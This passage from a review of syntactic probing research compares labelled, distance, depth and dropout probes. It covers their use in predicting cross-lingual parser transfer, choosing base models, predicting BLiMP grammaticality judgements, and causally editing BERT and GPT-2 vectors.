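Müller-Eberstein and colleagues replaced the depth probe with a matrix that labels each word and picks the root. Their decoder then grows the tree outwards from the root by shortest distance. This is Prim's algorithm, which finds the ordinary minimum spanning tree whichever word it starts from, so adding labels can't change a probe's UUAS, and a wrong root affects only the direction of links. Depth errors can do more harm in the 2020 decoder. If the probe predicts that "a" is shallower than "mouse" in "The cat chased a mouse", the decoder can't make the correct link and has to reverse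 it or attach "a" to another word.

The label matrix treats each word separately and does not use the predicted tree, so a word can have the right label and the wrong head, which earns no credit in LAS.

### Predicting how well a parser transfers between languages

A parser trained on one language can parse another, but its accuracy varies widely. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a full parser separately on treebanks in 13 languages and tested each version on all 13. On Japanese, the version trained on Japanese had a labeled attachment score (LAS) of 93, and the one trained on Arabic had a LAS of 8. Training a parser for every source language takes a lot of computing, so they asked whether a probe could predict these scores.

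Training the parser adjusts all of multilingual BERT, 183 million parameters in total, and takes about two hours. The labelled probe has 127,000 parameters and the unlabelled probe has 197,000. Both train in 15 to 20 minutes.

When the training and test languages were the same, the parser had an average UAS of 91 and the labelled probe 67. The unlabelled probe scored about 3 points higher than the labelled one, which the researchers attribute to its more complex decoder. On new languages, the labelled probe scored about 2 points higher than the unlabelled one.

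The researchers then correlated the probes' scores with the parser's across all 169 combinations of training and test language. Their baseline was the similarity of the two languages in a database of linguistic features.

| Predictor | Correlation with the parser's UAS | Correlation with the parser's LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two languages | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Unlabelled probe's UAS | 0.91 | not reported |
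| Labelled probe's UAS | 0.94 | not reported |
| Labelled probe's LAS | not reported | 0.97 |

The labelled probe therefore predicts the parser's UAS better, although it parses less accurately within a language.

The researchers also used a rank correlation to estimate how often the probe puts two source treebanks in the right order. For LAS, the estimate was 94%. The chance of picking the best of 13 treebanks would be lower.

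The step from 0.94 to 0.97 is harder to interpret than the step from 0.91 to 0.94, because the outcome changes too. The similarity baseline, which uses no probe, also does better on LAS than on UAS, by 0.06. LAS may be easier to predict in this data, so the table doesn't prove that labels add anything.

All the correlations probably look stronger than they would in practice. The 169 combinations include 13 in which the training and test languages are the same, and the parser and the probes all score far higher on these than on the others. Each treebank also appears many times, so the combinations are not independent. Both problems also apply to the baseline, however, and the probes still outperform it.

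Another analysis suggests why the labelled probe predicts better. For each pair of languages, the researchers measured the angle between the matrices that the probes had learned, assuming that similar matrices mean the model encodes the two languages similarly. Similarity between the label matrices had a correlation of 0.65 with the parser's UAS, compared with 0.60 for the distance matrices and 0.53 for the depth matrices. The unlabelled probe uses depth, which had the weakest correlation, to determine the direction of each dependency.

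### Choosing a language model for parsing

The transfer study used one language model. In a follow-up, *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) tested whether the labelled probe can pick the best model to build a parser on. They used treebanks in nine languages, and for each language they compared three multilingual models and one to three models trained for that language, making 46 combinations. For each combination, they trained the probe on the model's middle layer, then trained a full parser that could adjust the whole model.

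The probe's LAS ranked two combinations in the right order 79% of the time. Its rank correlation with the parser's LAS was 0.58, compared with 0.57 for UUAS, so including direction and labels in the metric made practically no difference to how well it predicted the parser's LAS.

The 79% figure apparently covers all pairs among the 46 combinations, but fewer than a tenth of those pairs compare two models on the same language, which is the comparison someone building a parser would need. The remaining pairs involve different languages, so the figure also counts correct predictions that one language is harder to parse than another. The researchers report that the probe also ranked models well within languages, but they give no separate figure.

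One model accounts for many of the mistakes. RemBERT, a multilingual model with 32 layers, had low probe scores but produced the best parser in four of the nine languages. Without it, the probe was right 89% of the time, and the ordinary correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.78. To find out why, the researchers trained the parser again without letting it adjust the language models. The Arabic results show the pattern:

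| Model | Probe's LAS | Parser's LAS, model unchanged | Parser's LAS, model adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 54.8 | 65 | 83.5 |
| XLM-R | 57.2 | 60 | 85.2 |
| RemBERT | 20.7 | 58 | 85.4 |

With the models unchanged, RemBERT did worse than the other two in every language except Ancient Greek. The researchers conclude that its vectors contain less information about dependencies and that it gains most of its accuracy during parser training. If they are right, the probe measured the vectors correctly, but the vectors poorly predicted what the model could learn.

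The Arabic figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the probe's linear form was not the problem. RemBERT is 34 points behind multilingual BERT with the probe but only 7 points behind with the more flexible parser, so RemBERT seems to contain much of the information in a form that the linear probe couldn't extract.

These results are good evidence that attachment scores help in choosing treebanks and models for a parser, but weaker evidence that the scores measure knowledge of syntax, because the probe and the parser learn from the same treebanks with the same conventions. Anything that makes a treebank hard for one is likely to make it hard for the other.

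### Attachment scores and grammatical judgement

Agarwal and colleagues chose accuracy on BLiMP as their outcome, which doesn't involve treebanks. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in each pair differ in one small respect. For example, one pair is "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

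The study covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers trained a structural probe, an orthogonal probe and a head-word probe on the Penn Treebank. Before training, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its vector at the layer in question, to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line to the results:

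$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \text{error}$$

If probe scores predicted grammatical judgement, $\beta_1$ would be clearly above zero.

The researchers also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are according to GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They compared only words with the same part of speech, so that the probe couldn't pick up grammar indirectly. They trained one version at the structural probe's best layer and another at the head-word probe's best layer. If the control probe's scores predicted BLiMP accuracy as well as the other probes' scores did, the likely explanation would be that some models have better vectors in general.

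| Probe (score) | All of BLiMP: $\beta_1$ | p-value | Anaphor agreement: $\beta_1$ | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (UUAS) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.019 |
| Orthogonal (UUAS) | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.173 | 0.002 |
| Head-word (UAS) | 0.0 | 0.998 | 0.102 | 1.0 |
| Control, structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| Control, head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

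A coefficient of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher is expected to have a BLiMP accuracy 1.3 points higher. None of the three syntactic probes had a statistically significant relationship with overall BLiMP accuracy. One version of the word-similarity control did, but its effect was tiny.

The only significant results for a single phenomenon came from anaphor agreement, which tests whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this is a coincidence, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms even though it has no information about syntax or word endings. That is a good reason to be cautious about isolated results, but it doesn't explain the anaphor agreement result, since the control didn't predict anaphor agreement and the structural probe's coefficient stayed significant when the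 researchers included both probes in the same regression.

For subject–verb agreement, where the tree should matter most, all three coefficients were slightly negative and far from significant.

### Looking at the link that matters

A sentence's UUAS counts every link, but only one may matter for the grammatical contrast. In the example, a model needs to connect "aggravate" with "prints" instead of "vase". Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four difficult sets of pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions, and checked whether the probe found the critical link. In three of the four sets, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in roughly 40% to 60% of sentences for most models.

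A mismatch rate that looks like chance can also reflect how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose a probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model judges 50% of the pairs correctly. Even if every correct judgement came from a sentence where the probe had succeeded, the two would disagree 40% of the time. A correlation between the two outcomes within each model would be more informative.

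Another test avoids this problem. For each model and each of the 67 sets, the researchers compared the UUAS of sentences in pairs that the model judged correctly with the UUAS of the rest. At least five of the 32 models had a significantly higher UUAS on the correctly judged pairs in only 8 sets, and no model did in 41 sets.

### Does this count against a particular probe or metric?

The study gives little reason to prefer one of its probes over the others. The structural and head-word probes ranked the models similarly, and their average scores on BLiMP had a moderate positive correlation. The structural and orthogonal probes gave even more similar results. Training on distances instead of heads is therefore unlikely to explain why probe scores were unrelated to grammatical judgement.

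It also doesn't show whether UUAS or DSpr is the better predictor, because the researchers used only attachment scores as syntactic predictors. They did use a Spearman correlation for the control probe, but on word similarities. DSpr might predict better because it depends more on how clauses fit together, or worse because word order alone accounts for much of the score. Computing DSpr would require no new training.

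One of several possible defenses of probes is that 32 models is a small sample. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 with BLiMP accuracy, and a correlation across 32 models must reach about 0.35 to be significant. The data are compatible with a coefficient anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.30, so a modest relationship could easily exist, although a strong one is unlikely.

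The models' scores also cover a fairly narrow range, which weakens correlations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this narrow range for BLiMP accuracy. Halving the spread of one score would typically reduce a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. But both scores varied widely on the four difficult sets, and the probes did no better there.

The probes were trained on newspaper text, while BLiMP's sentences are generated from templates. The probes' attachment scores were in a similar range on both, so the probes seem to generalize to the templated sentences. However, BLiMP's reference trees come from an automatic parser, and its mistakes would add noise to the scores.

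The study also covers only English. The researchers argue that a failure in English suggests the same result in other languages, but this isn't obvious. English verbs change form much less than those of many other languages, so a model may rely on its parse less often in English. Much of the success in predicting parsing accuracy also came from differences between languages, which an English-only study can't capture.

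### A probe trained on grammaticality itself

The vectors may contain the information a model needs to judge grammaticality in a form that a tree probe doesn't measure. Li and Kim (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They averaged a model's vectors separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its vector points more in that direction than against it.

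They trained this probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it with 25 models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of sentence pairs. The probe succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for the best, which has 14 billion. When used to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair, the probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than the models' own probabilities for small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate for large ones.

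A probe like this could succeed just by recognizing improbable sentences. To check, Li and Kim trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In sentences where they knew which word caused the violation, the probe worked at that word but not at the one before it.

This result is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' findings. A probe trained to recognize grammatical sentences has an obvious advantage in predicting grammatical judgement, and it doesn't show whether the model builds anything like a tree. The result does make it less likely that nothing in the vectors corresponds to BLiMP accuracy. Neither UUAS nor DSpr is the natural score for predicting grammatical judgement.

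### Editing vectors through a probe

Correlations across models do not show whether any one model uses the information a probe finds. For example, all 32 models might rely on their parse but differ in accuracy for other reasons. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the general point that information can be present in a model without playing any causal role. To test for a causal role, researchers change the vectors and see whether the model's output changes.

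Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where BERT has to fill the gap. If the woman saw both the boy and the dog, the missing word is "were". If "the dog" starts a new clause, it is "was". The researchers took BERT's vectors $z$ at one layer and adjusted them until a trained probe $p$ gave the parse $s'$ that they wanted. In its simplest form, each step is

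$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'} L\bigl(p(z'),\, s'\bigr)$$

where $z'$ starts out equal to $z$, $L$ is the probe's loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The probe stays fixed and only the vectors change. BERT's remaining layers then process the edited vectors as usual.

Edits through distance probes toward the parse that calls for "were" made plural verbs more likely, and the effect was significant across much of the middle of the network. Distance probes with extra non-linear layers had better probe scores than the linear one, and edits through them had larger effects. Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect.

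The researchers repeated the experiment with a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Probes scored well on its vectors too, but editing those vectors had no consistent effect on its answers. So a high UUAS or DSpr score doesn't guarantee that a model uses the syntactic information a probe extracts.

### When a lower DSpr goes with a larger effect

The probes may have caused the negative results. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a model may store the same information in several places. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses another, editing through the probe will not change the model's output.

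They tested for such copies by splitting BERT's vectors in half and estimating how much each half reveals about word depth. The first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information, like bits), the second 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7. If the halves held different information, the total would have been close to 4.8.

They solved this by switching off a random part of the vector at each step of the probe's training, so that the probe had to learn to use every copy. Edits through these dropout probes had much larger effects. Depth probes now worked on ordinary BERT, and both kinds of probe worked on the question-answering model. In one test on that model, edits at the second layer changed its predictions by at most 2% without dropout and by about 20% with it.

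Dropout lowered the distance probes' DSpr and the depth probes' root accuracy, but the probes with dropout were better at finding what the model uses. Someone choosing a distance probe by DSpr would therefore have picked the wrong one for this purpose. The researchers don't report UUAS for these probes, so it isn't clear whether UUAS would have been equally misleading.

Editing the model's vectors towards the correct parse also raised its score on a set of 288 questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where the correct answer is "the keys". This suggests that some of the model's mistakes came from a wrong parse rather than from ignoring the parse.

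Even edits made with dropout probes never moved predictions by more than 1% in two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of these models was 99% accurate on a set of difficult examples, so a model can do very well on a task that seems to need syntax even when these edits barely change its predictions.

Large edits may produce vectors unlike any that the model normally computes. The researchers suspect this is why the heaviest dropout stopped helping when they edited the vectors most strongly.

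### Comparing distance probes with parser-style probes

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an intervention study with both families of probe. It studies GPT-2, which processes text from left to right and so has to handle unfinished sentences. Its probes imitate a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees and repeatedly decides whether to link the top two or move on to the next word.

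One probe bases each decision on the predicted distance and depth of the two words at the top of the stack. A second feeds the two words' vectors to a small neural network and assumes nothing about distance. A third has no explicit stack and looks back over all the earlier words. The second probe had a higher unlabeled attachment score (UAS) than the first, and the researchers suggest that GPT-2's parsing may rely on something like a stack but not necessarily on distances. But the second probe is also more flexible, so it may have learned more from the treebank.

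Here too, the ranking depended on the metric. The probe without a stack assigned the highest probabilities to the correct decisions, but the neural network with a stack had the higher UAS.

Eisape and colleagues report that their probes could predict which continuation GPT-2 gives a higher probability after an ambiguous opening, and that they could change its behaviour by using the probes to edit its vectors. These results support the view that GPT-2 uses a partial parse, but they don't show that a higher UAS makes a probe better for interventions.

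An edit can also change a model's later vectors without affecting its output. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports that swapping the vector of the main verb changed the distances between later words. In 8 of the 13 models, the swap either brought the question word and the embedded subject closer together and moved the embedded subject and its verb farther apart, or did the reverse. The paper leaves open whether the models' behaviour depends on these distances.

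None of these studies edited vectors through the perceptron probe, so they can't show whether it or the structural probe is closer to what a model uses. An edit through the perceptron loss would stop as soon as the desired tree became the shortest, while an edit through the structural probe's loss would continue until every distance matched. The second edit would usually be larger and might change the output more for that reason alone. To compare the probes fairly, researchers would have to use edits of the same size, and use dropout in both probes so that neither misses a copy of the information.
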